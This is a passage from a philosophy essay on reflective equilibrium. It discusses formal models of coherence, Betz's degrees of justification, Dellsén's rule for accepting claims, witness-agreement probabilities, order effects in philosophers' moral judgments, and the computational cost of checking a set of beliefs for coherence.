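Another of their starting points, s2, s3, s4 and s5, is contradictory, because the person accepts s2 and "s2, so not-s4" is a valid argument against her view of the coat. In the global optimum she gives up s2 and keeps s4, so accepting the premise of a valid argument is not enough to require her to change her mind about the coat. Her judgments about blood, the coat and the child all fit under s1, and adopting it means giving up only the principle she began with, for a score of 0.998 against 0.992. This is a small example of background-relative sufficiency, with her initial commitments as the background.

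### How much depends on the settings

Rawls and Goodman don't say what the weights should be, so someone had to choose the values 0.35, 0.55 and 0.10. In *Virtuously Circular*, a dissertation on the model, Freivogel (2023) compares the weights to exchange rates, because they fix how much account a person will give up for a given gain in systematicity. Beisbart and colleagues leave open whether the method requires particular weights, whether the weights vary with the topic, or whether each person may set her own. They recognise that the last option lets the method cover more cases but makes its advice look arbitrary.

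The choice of weights can determine whether there is an equilibrium. Suppose the person with no view about blood uses weights of 0.1 for account, 0.1 for systematicity and 0.8 for faithfulness. By the same formulas, she scores highest only if she adopts s2 as her theory and still holds that buying the coat is wrong, although s2 implies that it isn't. This state is not an equilibrium, because her theory contradicts her commitments. Faithfulness counts for so much that she can't make her beliefs consistent without lowering her score. Critics who call reflective equilibrium too conservative are right about a method with weights like these, but their criticism doesn't hold for every choice of weights.

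Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, tested the model far more widely. They used pools of six to nine sentences with their negations, randomly generated arguments, and 36 combinations of weights. They also compared four versions of the model, two that keep the square in G and two that replace it with plain distance, so that G(x) = 1 − x. They point out in the *Introduction* that the original paper gives no reason for the square. Within each pair, one version lets a person replace her whole theory or all her commitments in one step, and the other lets her change her mind about only one sentence at a time. In total, they tested 576,000 set-ups.

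According to the report's *Summary*, all four versions do well at removing inconsistencies and at keeping consistent starting points consistent, but full equilibria are rather rare among the end states. The 75 per cent in the original paper came from a single small example with favourable weights, while the wider test included many weightings that favour faithfulness. For the versions without the square, Freivogel and Cacean proved that if account counts for more than faithfulness, every global optimum has a perfect match between theory and commitments, and that if faithfulness counts for more, the person keeps all her initial commitments.

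They draw no general conclusion about how well the model performs, because its behaviour depends so much on the set-up, and they say their results give no solid basis for predictions about larger pools. They also found that the measure of systematicity is flawed, because it gives the highest score to any theory with one principle, however little that theory implies.

Replacing the square with plain distance, while keeping the original weights, does not change the verdicts on the coat. The person with five initial judgments still faces a tie, the one who condemns the ticket still ends up condemning the coat, and the one with no view about blood still ends up permitting the coat. These verdicts depend only on how many commitments each person loses under each principle, and both versions of G rank those losses in the same order.

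A more serious limit is that the model covers only narrow reflective equilibrium and has no separate place for background theories. Beisbart and colleagues suggest treating the listed arguments as valid *given* the background theories. This lets background theories affect the outcome, but a person in the model cannot revise them. Clara's best reply to Singer was to deny the premise that giving up all her luxuries over a lifetime is no significant sacrifice. She can't make that reply in the seven-sentence example, because that premise is built into the link from s1 to s4. One could add it to the pool as a separate sentence, so that s4 follows only from s1 and the premise together. She could then reject it, but something else would still have to stay in the background. Daniels thought that background theories play a large part in settling moral disagreements, and the model doesn't show what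 happens when those theories change.

### Counting coherent positions

The model finds the best outlook for one person, but Gregor Betz, one of its three designers, had earlier proposed a measure that doesn't depend on anybody's starting point. *On degrees of justification* (Betz 2011) defines a thesis's degree of justification as the share of all coherent positions on which the thesis is true. A position accepts or rejects every sentence, and it is coherent if it never accepts all the premises of a listed argument while rejecting the conclusion. A conditional version counts only the coherent positions that accept certain other sentences. Betz shows that both versions obey the rules of probability.

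An earlier example shows how the measure works, though the counts are not Betz's. Let p1 be the claim that everyone has an inalienable right to life, p2 the claim that execution violates it, and c the conclusion that the death penalty is wrong. Without any argument, there are eight ways to accept or reject the three sentences, and c is accepted in four of them. The argument "p1, p2, so c" rules out only accepting both premises and rejecting c. Since c is accepted in four of the seven remaining positions, its degree of justification rises from 1/2 to 4/7.

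Now an opponent argues that executions deter murder (q1), that no punishment that deters murder is wrong (q2), and therefore that the death penalty is not wrong. The five sentences have 32 combinations of truth values, of which 24 are coherent, and c is true in 12 of those.

| Sentences taken as given | Share for c before the counterargument | Share for c afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| none | 4/7 (57%) | 12/24 (50%) |
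| p1 | 2/3 (67%) | 6/10 (60%) |
| p1 and p2 | 1/1 (100%) | 3/3 (100%) |

The opponent's argument doesn't mention the right to life, but it lowers the standing of c for anyone who accepts only p1, and for anyone who accepts neither p1 nor p2. It does not change the standing of c for someone who accepts both, who must still accept c and now has to reject q1 or q2. If someone accepts all four premises, there are no coherent positions left to count, so the conditional degree is undefined and they have to give up at least one premise.

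Whether outside beliefs affect the standing of a conclusion therefore depends on which kind of standing we mean. Taken together, the premises of a valid argument fully support its conclusion, whatever other beliefs we add. The support from only some of the premises can change when someone produces a new argument about the same conclusion, and whether a person should finally accept the conclusion can change with beliefs that neither support nor contradict it directly. Both models assume that full support is stable, because they take the validity of each argument as given, and they cannot represent defeasible arguments such as the detective's. Beisbart and colleagues suggest that one could extend their model to inductive arguments but leave that for later work.

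Defenders of the argument-by-argument view can agree with everything in the table, and so can holists, who were mainly concerned with acceptance. The middle row is more awkward for anyone who hopes to grade an argument using only its text. An assessor who reads only p1 and c has to decide whether to supply p2. If she does, the conclusion follows and no rival argument can affect the inference, but otherwise the degree of support depends on what other arguments have been made.

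Betz's measure can also explain the effect of the belief about blood. The seven sentences of the earlier example allow 36 coherent positions, and buying the coat is wrong in half of them. It is wrong in 10 of the 19 positions that include the duty to give blood (53 per cent), and in 8 of the 18 in which the nurse's ticket is permissible (44 per cent). So the judgment about blood slightly supports the conclusion that buying the coat is wrong, and the judgment about the ticket counts slightly against it, although none of the three implies another.

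Using the unconditional degree to grade an argument would be a mistake, because it depends on how many sentences the premises are written in. Singer's argument has four premises and a conclusion, so validity leaves 31 coherent positions, and his conclusion is true in 16 of them, or 52 per cent. If he had combined his premises into one sentence, the share would have been 2/3, and the same reasoning would have seemed stronger. The measure also counts every coherent position equally, including those that deny that starvation is bad. Equal counting is only one of many possible measures of support, so Carnap's difficulty about choosing among them applies here too.

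Betz thinks a person has reason to believe high-scoring theses to the extent that holding them makes her position more robust. If a thesis is true on most coherent positions, a later change of mind is less likely to force her to give it up. This is a reason to prefer such beliefs if she wants a stable outlook, but it isn't obviously a reason to think them true.

### Accepting a conclusion that is probably false

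Neither model represents how confident a person is. In *Probabilifying Reflective Equilibrium*, Dellsén starts with confidence, treating a person's considered judgments as her degrees of belief, or credences. He then asks which claims she should *accept*, that is, use as premises when she decides what to think or do. In equilibrium, her credences obey the laws of probability, and what she accepts follows from a single theory.

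Dellsén rejects the obvious rule of accepting every claim whose probability is high enough, because it can require someone to accept the parts of a theory but not the whole. Suppose the threshold is 75 per cent, and a person is 80 per cent confident of each of two independent claims. She should then accept each claim but not both together, since the probability of both is only 64 per cent. It is hard to see what it could mean to use two claims as premises without using their combination. The rule could even require her to accept every particular verdict of utilitarianism while refusing to accept utilitarianism.

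Dellsén's alternative is to compare *comprehensive* theories, which answer every question someone has about the topic, and to accept whatever follows from the most probable one. A claim doesn't have to reach any particular probability by itself, so even an improbable claim may deserve acceptance because it belongs to the best theory. Dellsén thinks this explains why philosophers "bite the bullet". A utilitarian may find it hard to believe that the sheriff should frame an innocent man, but accept it because it follows from the theory she finds most probable overall. Accepting it doesn't require her to become more confident of it.

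Suppose a reader of Singer is considering three comprehensive theories. The first, which implies that buying the coat is wrong, has a probability of 40 per cent. The other two, which imply that it isn't wrong, have probabilities of 35 and 25 per cent. By Dellsén's rule she should accept that buying the coat is wrong, though she thinks it 60 per cent likely that it isn't. Then a book about the history of property persuades her to shift ten points from the least probable theory to the one at 35 per cent. Her confidence that buying the coat is wrong is still 40 per cent, but the most probable theory, at 45 per cent, is now one that implies it isn't wrong, so she should accept that instead.

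This makes acceptance depend on outside beliefs even more than Beisbart and colleagues do, because the conclusion's standing changes while its probability stays the same. The result is strange, and there is some reason to resist it. Theories are comprehensive only relative to a set of questions, so she could change the outcome by asking more questions. Suppose, in the original case, that she becomes curious about a further question on which the leading theory has two equally probable versions, while the other theories each give a definite answer. The leading theory splits into two theories at 20 per cent each, the one at 35 per cent takes the lead, and her verdict on the coat changes because she asked about something else.

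Dellsén mentions a stricter version, which requires the best theory to be *much* more probable than any rival that denies the claim. Under this version, she would accept neither verdict on the coat while the leading theories were close in probability. That seems more sensible when the differences are so small, though it leaves her with fewer conclusions to act on.

### Several equilibria for one person

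The person who begins with all five judgments can reach either of two full equilibria, one in which buying the coat is wrong and one in which it isn't. Her initial commitments favour neither, and in the model a random choice at the first step determines which one she reaches. Rawls left open whether reflective equilibrium is unique. The model shows that it need not be, even for one person with fixed weights and a fixed set of arguments.

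This creates a problem for the idea of acceptance in equilibrium, because we need to know which equilibrium we mean. On a permissive view, she would be justified in settling in either. But if she learned that she condemns the coat only because she happened to try one theory before another, she would have good reason to reconsider, just as she would if she learned that she had formed the belief by tossing a coin.

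A more cautious answer is that she should accept only what both equilibria have in common. Dellsén's rule is more cautious still, since it doesn't allow her to accept anything when two comprehensive theories tie for first place. He says he is unsure what to say about such cases, and suggests that one could change the rule so that she accepts whatever all the tied theories entail. In the seven-sentence example, the changed rule leaves her with the judgment that the passer-by ought to save the drowning child. It leaves her with no view about blood, coats, tickets or taxes, though she still has to decide whether to buy the coat.

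She could also treat the tie as a sign that she hasn't considered enough cases. One changed judgment can break it, as the table of starting points shows, so the result may depend on which further cases she happens to think of. Exact ties are probably rare among real people, who are surer of some judgments than others. Near-ties should be much more common, and they raise the same difficulty, because nobody can defend the weights precisely enough that the difference between 0.998 and 0.992 should settle a moral question.

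A similar question arises about the 5 per cent of random runs that stopped short of a global optimum. Someone in that position has followed every rule and can't improve her outlook by revising her theory alone or her commitments alone, yet a better one exists. Beisbart and colleagues ask whether justification comes from following the procedure or from reaching the best state, and say that the literature has paid too little attention to the difference. She is justified in her conclusions if following the procedure is enough, but not if she must reach the best state, and she might have no way of knowing that she hasn't reached it.

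The prospects for agreement between people are worse. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) built a separate model in which every individual is guaranteed to reach equilibrium. Even with many constraints on how the individuals deliberated, they found it surprisingly difficult for a community to converge on a small number of equilibria. Real people may have ways of reaching agreement that the simulated individuals lack, but the result still counts against the hope that people who each reflect carefully will end up agreeing without further effort.

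## Can agreement among beliefs create support, or only add to it?

In the seven-sentence example, a person could not use coherence alone to decide whether to buy the coat. Her initial judgments decided that, and if they had no credibility of their own, it is hard to see why keeping more of them should count in an outlook's favour.

### The credibility objection

Brandt made this complaint in 1979, arguing that a more coherent set of beliefs is better justified than a less coherent one only if some of the beliefs are initially *credible*, and not merely believed. Observation makes some scientific beliefs credible, but Brandt saw nothing that does the same for moral convictions, however firm. Knight quotes his question: "Is one coherent set of fictions supposed to be better than another?" Brandt need not mean that moral beliefs are false. A novelist who invents a street in Lisbon may happen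 to describe a real one, but her description is no evidence that the street exists.

In 2010 Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath described a man who judges that morality requires people to kill at random now and then. He is calm, confident and well informed, and he has nothing to gain, so his judgment meets the usual conditions for a considered judgment. If he fits his other beliefs to it without making a mistake, he reaches reflective equilibrium and still holds an unreasonable view. Kelly and McGrath think science does better, because a biologist who starts with baseless opinions about fruit flies but follows the best procedures impeccably will either lose those opinions or end up with good reason to hold them.

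Knight replied to them in a 2017 chapter that the man had his judgment before he started, so the method did not lead him to it, and that a wide comparison of principles, arguments and background theories is very likely to remove it. He also changes the fruit fly case so that the biologist believes God created fruit flies within the last 10,000 years and that she has a religious duty to disregard any evidence against this. Knight thinks scientific procedure would not make her beliefs reasonable either.

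The new fruit fly case is not a fair parallel, because a biologist who disregards evidence has stopped following scientific procedure, while the man in Kelly and McGrath's example has broken no rule of reflective equilibrium. Knight's prediction that wide reflection would remove the judgment is more plausible. But it would do so through the man's other judgments, such as his judgment that his sister's death would be terrible. These can count against random killing only if they already have some credibility.

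Elgin accepts this. She presumes in favour of beliefs with *initial tenability*, so a person's starting commitments have some weight before she considers how well they fit together. Baumberger and Brun, whose account is close to Elgin's, require that enough of the commitments a person ends up with have some credibility that does not come from coherence. This requirement is much weaker than the self-evidence that some intuitionists look for, since initial tenability can be slight and a person can lose it. It does not exclude the judgment about random killing, which is initially tenable for the man who makes it, but his other judgments also have initial tenability and so can outweigh it.

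Scanlon replies that the objection neglects the process. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the method includes learning more about our considered judgments, and perhaps modifying them, as we look for principles that would account for them. Someone who has done this surely has a more credible view than someone whose opinions are half-formed and contradictory. Reflection can also bring in new information, as when Oona suspected that envy lay behind her judgment about the American economy. But if she learns that envy produced the judgment, she learns that it deserves less trust than she gave it. Scanlon's reply therefore works best if judgments that don't have such a source deserve some trust.

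Most defenders of reflective equilibrium refuse to screen out bad judgments at the start by admitting only those that people have evidence for. Knight's example is the judgment that no fellow citizen should starve when this is avoidable. He can point to the pain and the eventual death, but he doubts that these facts alone are evidence for a moral claim, so the screening would exclude one of his firmest judgments. In 2006 he still excluded judgments that contained logical or factual errors, but by 2017 he had dropped this rule too, because people disagree about what counts as an error and need their other theories to settle it. That is a good reason to let doubtful judgments in, but it doesn't answer Brandt's question of why any of them should have credibility.

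Fanselow (2011), in *Moral Intuitions and Their Role in Justification*, takes the opposite approach to Elgin. He holds that intuitions that survive reflection get their credibility from what they contribute to the coherence of a person's beliefs. When two beliefs conflict, the person should keep whichever contributes more. If he is right, agreement creates support, and no judgment needs to have support beforehand.

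### Reports from unreliable witnesses

Philosophers have tested this idea with probabilities. In 1946 C. I. Lewis observed that if several rather unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story, the story may be very likely to be true even though no one would have believed any of them alone. BonJour later used the example to defend coherentism, and claimed that the same holds even if the witnesses have no credibility individually.

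Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and a witness will report it with probability 0.6 if it is true and 0.4 if it is false. In 100 such cases, the claim is true in 50, and the witness reports it in 30 of those. It is false in the other 50, and he reports it in 20 of those. Of his 50 reports, 30 are true, so his report raises the probability that the claim is true from 0.50 to 0.60.

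A second witness is independent of the first if, once we know whether the claim is true, knowing what the first said doesn't help us predict what the second will say. We can then multiply the probabilities of their reports. Both witnesses report a true claim with probability 0.36 and a false one with probability 0.16, so the probability that the claim is true rises to 0.36/0.52, or 0.69.

| What we learn | Chance of this if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Probability of the claim |
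|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.60 |
| Two independent reports | 0.360 | 0.160 | 0.69 |
| Three independent reports | 0.216 | 0.064 | 0.77 |
| Three copies of one report | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.60 |
| Three independent reports by witnesses who toss coins | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.50 |

Ten independent reports would bring the probability to 0.98, so Lewis was right that agreement can make up for weak witnesses. But copies of one report add nothing, because anyone who hears the first can predict the others. The same is true of several answers from one AI system if they all repeat a single error. The coin-tossers' agreement also adds nothing, since they would agree just as often if the claim were false. Huemer argued on this basis in *Probability, Coherence, Justification* that witnesses with no credibility individually have none together, an objection he recalls in *Does Probability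 Theory Refute Coherentism?*

### An exception, and its price

The last row of the table depends on the witnesses' independence, and Huemer argued in 2007 that coherentists can reject the assumptions behind such results. A case with ten suspects, which William Roche uses in *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement*, can show why this matters. Each suspect, including a man called Smith, has a probability of 0.1 of being the criminal. We can add two witnesses, interviewed separately, who know who did it. There is a 10 per cent chance that both are honest and will name the criminal. Otherwise both are protecting him, and each names one of the nine innocent suspects at random.

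Out of 1,000 such cases, Smith is guilty in 100. The witnesses are honest in 10 of those, and the first witness names Smith in all 10. Someone else is guilty in the other 900. The witnesses lie in 810 of those, and the first witness happens to name Smith in 90 of the 810. The first witness therefore names Smith in 100 cases and is right in 10, so his testimony alone leaves the probability of Smith's guilt at 0.1. The same is true of the second witness.

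They *both* name Smith in the same 10 cases when he is guilty. When he is innocent, two liars choosing at random both name him only once in 81 times, which makes another 10 cases. So if both name him, the probability that he is guilty is 0.5, which shows that agreement can create support even when neither report supports his guilt alone.

The agreement raises the probability because we know that the two are either both honest or both lying independently. If the liars had agreed in advance on a single innocent man to accuse, both would name Smith in 90 of the cases in which he is innocent, and the probability would stay at 0.1. Agreement alone provides no reason to trust the sources individually or to think that their errors would not coincide, so anyone who says that it supports a set of beliefs needs one of these reasons from elsewhere.

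This is a problem for Fanselow's view if we want the surviving intuitions to be likely true, because moral errors often have shared causes. A person's self-interest can affect all her judgments about spending, and a custom can affect a whole society's judgments about women or foreigners. Agreement among such judgments is more like agreement among liars who decided beforehand whom to accuse.

In *Bayesian Epistemology*, Olsson explains how putting coherentism in terms of probability has clarified the relation between coherence and truth. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed in 2003, and Olsson in 2005, that no measure of coherence can guarantee that the more coherent of two sets of claims is the more probable, even if the claims come from independent and equally reliable sources.

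Suppose two stories each contain three claims, and each story has a 10 per cent chance of being entirely true. The first story has a 20 per cent chance of containing exactly one false claim and a 70 per cent chance of containing three. The second has a 10 per cent chance of containing exactly one false claim and an 80 per cent chance of containing exactly two. For each story, three independent witnesses report one claim each.

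| Chance of reporting a true claim / a false claim | First story entirely true | Second story entirely true |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 / 0.40 | 23% | 19% |
| 0.95 / 0.05 | 90% | 93% |

The stories are the same in both rows, so whichever we call more coherent, some witnesses would make the other more probable. How much a story's coherence supports it depends on who is reporting it. A person who has made her moral outlook more coherent may well have improved it, but she cannot infer from the added coherence alone that it is now more likely to be true.

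### Are moral judgments reports?

To apply these results to ethics, we have to treat a considered judgment as a report of a moral fact. This requires at least three assumptions. There must be a fact that does not depend on the judgment. People must be more likely to make the judgment if it is true than if it is false. And we need some idea of how independent the judgments are of each other, because otherwise we cannot tell a second report from a copy of the first.

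Knight defends the second assumption by arguing that calm and impartial people have cleared away some distortions, and that there is no reason to think this takes them further from the truth. He also argues that we can't be certain subjectivism is false. On a subjectivist view, believing a moral claim is all or much of what makes it true, so the fact that someone believes a claim makes it at least slightly more likely to be true.

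The argument from subjectivism is ingenious but gives beliefs very little support. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that belief alone makes moral claims true, and that otherwise a given claim has a probability of 0.5 whether or not anyone believes it. Believing the claim then raises its probability to 0.51. The same is true of the judgment in favour of random killing. Knight could reply that he only needs to put believed claims ahead of unbelieved ones, and that the rest of the method will separate good beliefs from bad. But if every judgment gets the same small increase, we cannot use it to choose between two conflicting judgments.

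Constructivists reject the first assumption. They hold that moral principles are correct because suitable people would accept them by a suitable procedure, such as a choice in Rawls's original position. On this view, no fact about justice exists before the procedure, so it makes no sense to ask how likely people are to make a judgment if it is true. Rawls called reflective equilibrium "a kind of psychology" that does not presuppose objective moral truths. If fit with our considered judgments is part of what makes a principle correct, coherence can create support even though those judgments are not evidence of an independent fact.

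Constructivism answers Brandt's complaint that nobody has shown moral convictions to be reliable, but constructivists still need to say which judgments the procedure may use. If it may use any judgment, someone who favours random killing can construct a morality of his own. If it may use only the judgments of reasonable people, some judgments count as reasonable before the construction begins. Rawls claims objectivity for his constructivism only for limited political purposes, and the difficulty is less serious among citizens who already share some ideas about fairness.

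For anyone who thinks there are moral facts to discover, the witness results favour the argument-by-argument view on one point. Unless they have special knowledge of how the errors in their judgments are related, each judgment must have some support that does not come from agreement, and an assessor can ask how much. The judgment that the passer-by ought to save the drowning child has some support before it is compared with anything else. But the figures 0.6 and 0.4 describe the judge as well as the judgment, so the assessor can't estimate them from the premise alone and also needs beliefs about how the judge came to hold it.

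### Counting one judgment twice

Daniels saw that copying could also undermine wide reflective equilibrium. Background theories are supposed to add support beyond the fit between judgments and principles, but they can't if they rest on the same judgments the principles already fit. His *independence constraint* therefore requires background theories to support the principles on grounds "to some degree independent" of that fit.

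The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of counting the same judgment twice. A woman judges that no one should be very badly off, which supports a principle of justice with the same content. She then offers further support from two background theories. Luck egalitarianism holds that no one should be badly off except through their own genuine choice, and hard determinism holds that no one is responsible for their choices. Together they imply that no one should be badly off at all. But when someone asks why she believes in hard determinism, she says it is because no one should be very badly off, so the further support depends on the judgment she started with.

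Suppose instead that she accepted hard determinism after studying physics and the philosophy of causation, before she had any view about poverty. Her principle now has support from two directions. In terms of the witness example, the circular argument leaves the probability at 0.60, and the independent one raises it to 0.69. Most real cases fall in between. If there is an even chance that the second report only copies the first, two matching reports raise the probability slightly, to 0.63. Daniels was therefore right to ask for only some independence.

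D. W. Haslett, a critic of reflective equilibrium, thought people could use a trick to satisfy the constraint. They could hold back some of their moral judgments when fitting their principles, then use them later as fresh support for the background theories. Knight replies that this misunderstands the constraint. If a judgment supports the principle, it already counts toward that principle, whether or not anyone has mentioned it, so no one may use it again to support a background theory. This seems correct, although it requires people to know which of their judgments support which beliefs, and they often don't.

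DePaul thought the constraint unnecessary because someone who deliberately invents background beliefs to suit her moral judgments is not following the method. But people can also reason in a circle without noticing. Clara believes that morality must leave people room for lives of their own. This belief gives her a new reason to reject Singer's principle if she holds it because of what friendship and raising children require, but not if she holds it because the nurse's ticket and other people's holidays seem permissible. She could be sincere and still not know which of these is her reason.

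Daniels also meant the constraint to expose principles that fit our judgments by accident. Suppose someone who has only ever thought about killing human beings concludes that killing is wrong because the victim is human. This principle fits all her judgments. But a background theory about what makes death bad for the one who dies might show that the loss of a future matters instead, and some animals may also have a future. DePaul answers that she could discover the accident simply by considering more cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Holmgren suggests that combining the two approaches may be better than either alone.

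Combining them seems sensible, because more cases do not always mean more evidence. Clara can think of a hundred innocent purchases, but if a single conviction about private property produces all hundred verdicts, they give her no more evidence than one would. Fanselow argues against the independence constraint, but even if we do not make it a rule of the method, we still need to avoid double counting under the ordinary rules for adding up evidence.

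### The order in which philosophers meet the cases

Whether judgments are independent is partly a psychological question. Schwitzgebel and Cushman, in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), tested whether philosophers' verdicts depend on the order and wording of the cases. They wrote to philosophy and other departments in the United States, and their sample included 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, almost all of them doctorates, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects.

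Each participant read two stories about a runaway boxcar that will kill five people. In *Switch*, someone can turn the boxcar onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one person. The other story was either *Push*, in which someone can shove a hiker into the boxcar's path, or *Drop*, in which someone can pull a lever to drop a person into its path. Participants rated each action from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). Half of them were also told to think about arguments on both sides and other versions of the case, and had to wait at least fifteen seconds before answering.

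Participants gave turning the boxcar onto the sidetrack an average rating of 3.2 when they read *Switch* first and 4.2 when they read it second. These figures show that many people who had just condemned pushing or dropping someone gave *Switch* the same rating.

| Participants who gave both actions the same rating | *Switch* first | *Switch* second |
|---|---|---|
| *Push* and *Switch*, all participants | 24% | 45% |
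| *Drop* and *Switch*, all participants | 46% | 70% |
| Either pair, philosophy professors specialising in ethics | 26% | 56% |

The specialists showed a larger shift than other philosophers, but the difference was not statistically significant. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that order effects were no smaller among philosophers than among other academics. Nor were they smaller among philosophers who claimed expertise on these cases or said they had held stable opinions about them. Participants in the reflection group took about twice as long to answer, but order affected them as much as it affected the others.

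Wording mattered even more. Participants read about a disaster that would kill hundreds of people, and chose between a programme with a certain result and a gamble with the same average result. For a disease threatening 800 people, the safe programme would save 200, and the gamble had a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. In the first such question, 32 per cent of the philosophers chose the gamble when the wording described how many people would "be saved", and 79 per cent chose it when the wording described how many would "die". The figures for the other academics were 43 and 83 per cent.

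Some participants may have read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the safe programme more attractive under that wording. But Schwitzgebel and Cushman point out that the wording would then have affected the second question as much as the first, and it didn't. They also say they still find it hard to believe that the leading writers on these cases would change their minds depending on the order. The study compared groups, so it doesn't show which individuals would have answered differently, and a minute or two of thought is much less than Rawls had in mind. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* says that later research has confirmed the order effects.

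The evidence about principles is less clear. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order of the cases also affected which principles philosophers later endorsed. One was the doctrine of double effect, which says that it is worse to harm someone as a means to saving others than as a side effect. In the 2012 study, 62 per cent of philosophers endorsed it after one order and 46 per cent after the other. In the 2015 study, the shares were 59 and 62 per cent, so the effect did not reappear. We therefore can't assume that order has no effect on which principles people endorse, or that it affects them as much as it affects verdicts on cases.

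This does not affect an argument's validity, but it does affect how an assessor judges the premises. Singer's readers think about the drowning child before they think about their own spending. The experiments did not test his essay, but they give a reader some reason to ask whether she would have found his principle as convincing if she had first thought about the nurse's concert ticket.

Order effects create a further problem for holists because they make judgments less independent. If someone rates *Switch* badly because she has just read *Push*, her second verdict partly depends on her first, and a principle that fits both has less support than it seems to. Defenders of wide reflective equilibrium can answer that such findings belong among the background theories, so someone who knows about them can correct her judgments. But 62 per cent of the philosophers already knew about framing effects,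 and the wording influenced them no less. Such a person would have to change how she collects her judgments, for instance by returning to the same cases some weeks later in the opposite order and giving little weight to any verdict that has changed.

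## Can anyone assess a whole set of moral beliefs?

People can return to the same cases some weeks later to recheck a handful of verdicts, but wide reflective equilibrium takes in every plausible principle and all the relevant arguments. Rawls doubted that anyone could reach it. He compared his own principles with only a few familiar rivals, and said in a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that this "moves us closer to the philosophical ideal; it does not, of course, achieve it". The task also grows as people work on it. For example, an argument against utilitarianism prompts philosophers to devise new versions of the theory, and each version attracts further arguments.

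Holists may be unable to apply their own standard. Whether we should then go back to judging arguments one at a time depends partly on why the standard is so hard to apply. A person may be unable to list all her beliefs, or she may have a complete list and still be unable to work out whether they fit together.

### How fast the possibilities multiply

A complete position is a choice to accept or reject each sentence on a list, so n sentences allow 2ⁿ complete positions. The seven sentences about Singer allow 128, twenty sentences allow about a million, and 138 allow about 3.5 × 10⁴¹.

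Christopher Cherniak, who had earlier criticised philosophers, including Quine, for idealising human memory (Cherniak 1983), illustrated the size of this number in his 1986 book *Minimal Rationality*. He imagined a computer that tests a set of beliefs for consistency by checking every complete position, each in the time light takes to cross a proton. It could not have finished checking 138 beliefs even if it had been running since the Big Bang, which he put at twenty billion years ago. His arithmetic is correct. Light crosses a proton in about 5.6 × 10⁻²⁴ seconds, so the computer would have checked about 1.1 × 10⁴¹ positions, roughly a third of the total.

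Cherniak's estimate applies to one very slow method. Modern programs can rule out huge blocks of positions at once, and they often settle problems with many thousands of sentences. But no known program is fast on every problem, and most computer scientists believe that none could be. The underlying conjecture is unproved and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory*, is often regarded as the most fundamental in the field. How hard it is to check a particular set of beliefs depends on how they are connected as well as how many there are.

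Judging arguments one at a time doesn't entirely avoid the problem. We test whether an argument is valid by checking whether its premises are consistent with the denial of its conclusion. This is easy for Singer's argument because it has only five sentences.

### Coherence as a set of weighted constraints

A consistent set of beliefs may still fit together badly. In 1998 Paul Thagard and Karsten Verbeurgt proposed a definition of coherence that covers more than consistency. They start with a set of elements, such as beliefs, and links between pairs of them. A positive link joins two elements that support each other, and we satisfy it by accepting both or rejecting both. A negative link joins two that conflict, and we satisfy it by accepting one and rejecting the other. Each link has a weight, and the most coherent way to divide the elements into accepted and rejected is the one whose satisfied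 links have the greatest total weight. To give a belief some initial credibility, we link it to a special element that we always accept.

Here is a small example, with weights invented for the purpose.

| Link | Kind | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The passer-by ought to save the child – initial credibility | positive | 4 |
| The nurse may buy her ticket – initial credibility | positive | 1 |
| Singer's principle – the passer-by ought to save the child | positive | 3 |
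| Singer's principle – the nurse may buy her ticket | negative | 3 |
| Singer's principle – morality leaves room for one's own life | negative | 2 |
| Morality leaves room for one's own life – the nurse may buy her ticket | positive | 2 |

There are sixteen ways to accept or reject the four beliefs. The best is to accept Singer's principle and the judgment about the child and reject the other two, which satisfies links worth 14 out of 15. Accepting everything except Singer's principle satisfies links worth 12.

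With four beliefs we can try every division into accepted and rejected, but each further belief doubles the number of divisions. Thagard and Verbeurgt proved that the general problem is NP-hard, so a fast method guaranteed to find the best division would also solve a large class of other problems for which nobody has found a fast method. They therefore considered methods that look for a good division without trying them all.

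The simplest method is to take the beliefs one at a time and accept or reject each according to how well it fits with those already settled. If a person considers the child, Singer's principle, the nurse and the belief about room for one's own life, in that order, she reaches the division that scores 14. If she considers the nurse first, then room for one's own life, Singer's principle and the child, she reaches the one that scores 12. From there, changing her mind about any single belief lowers the score. To reach 14, she has to change her mind about the principle, the nurse and room for one's own life together.

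Another method builds a network with a unit for each belief. Activity in one unit raises activity in the units it supports and lowers it in those it conflicts with. Once the network settles, we accept the beliefs whose units are active. This often works well, but it isn't guaranteed to. A third method, borrowed from mathematical optimisation, guarantees a score that is on average at least about 88 per cent of the best possible.

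A division of the beliefs that is guaranteed to score close to the best may still give the wrong verdict. Suppose the person is much surer of her judgment about the nurse, so that the weight on its initial credibility rises from 1 to 4. The best division now rejects Singer's principle, with a score of 15 out of 18. The division that accepts the principle and condemns the nurse still scores 14, or 93 per cent of the best score. Someone who reached that division would come close to the most coherent set of beliefs but have the wrong answer to her question.

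Thagard applied the model to moral questions in *Ethical Coherence* (1998), where his main example is capital punishment. He argues that a moral conclusion has to satisfy four kinds of constraint together. Principles must fit judgments about cases, factual claims such as whether executions deter murder must fit the evidence, policies must serve our goals, and we must treat similar cases alike. This is closer to wide reflective equilibrium than a model with only judgments and principles is, because someone who changes her mind about deterrence may have to change her mind about the death penalty. But a person still has to choose the elements, links and weights before a computer can use them, and much moral disagreement is about those choices.

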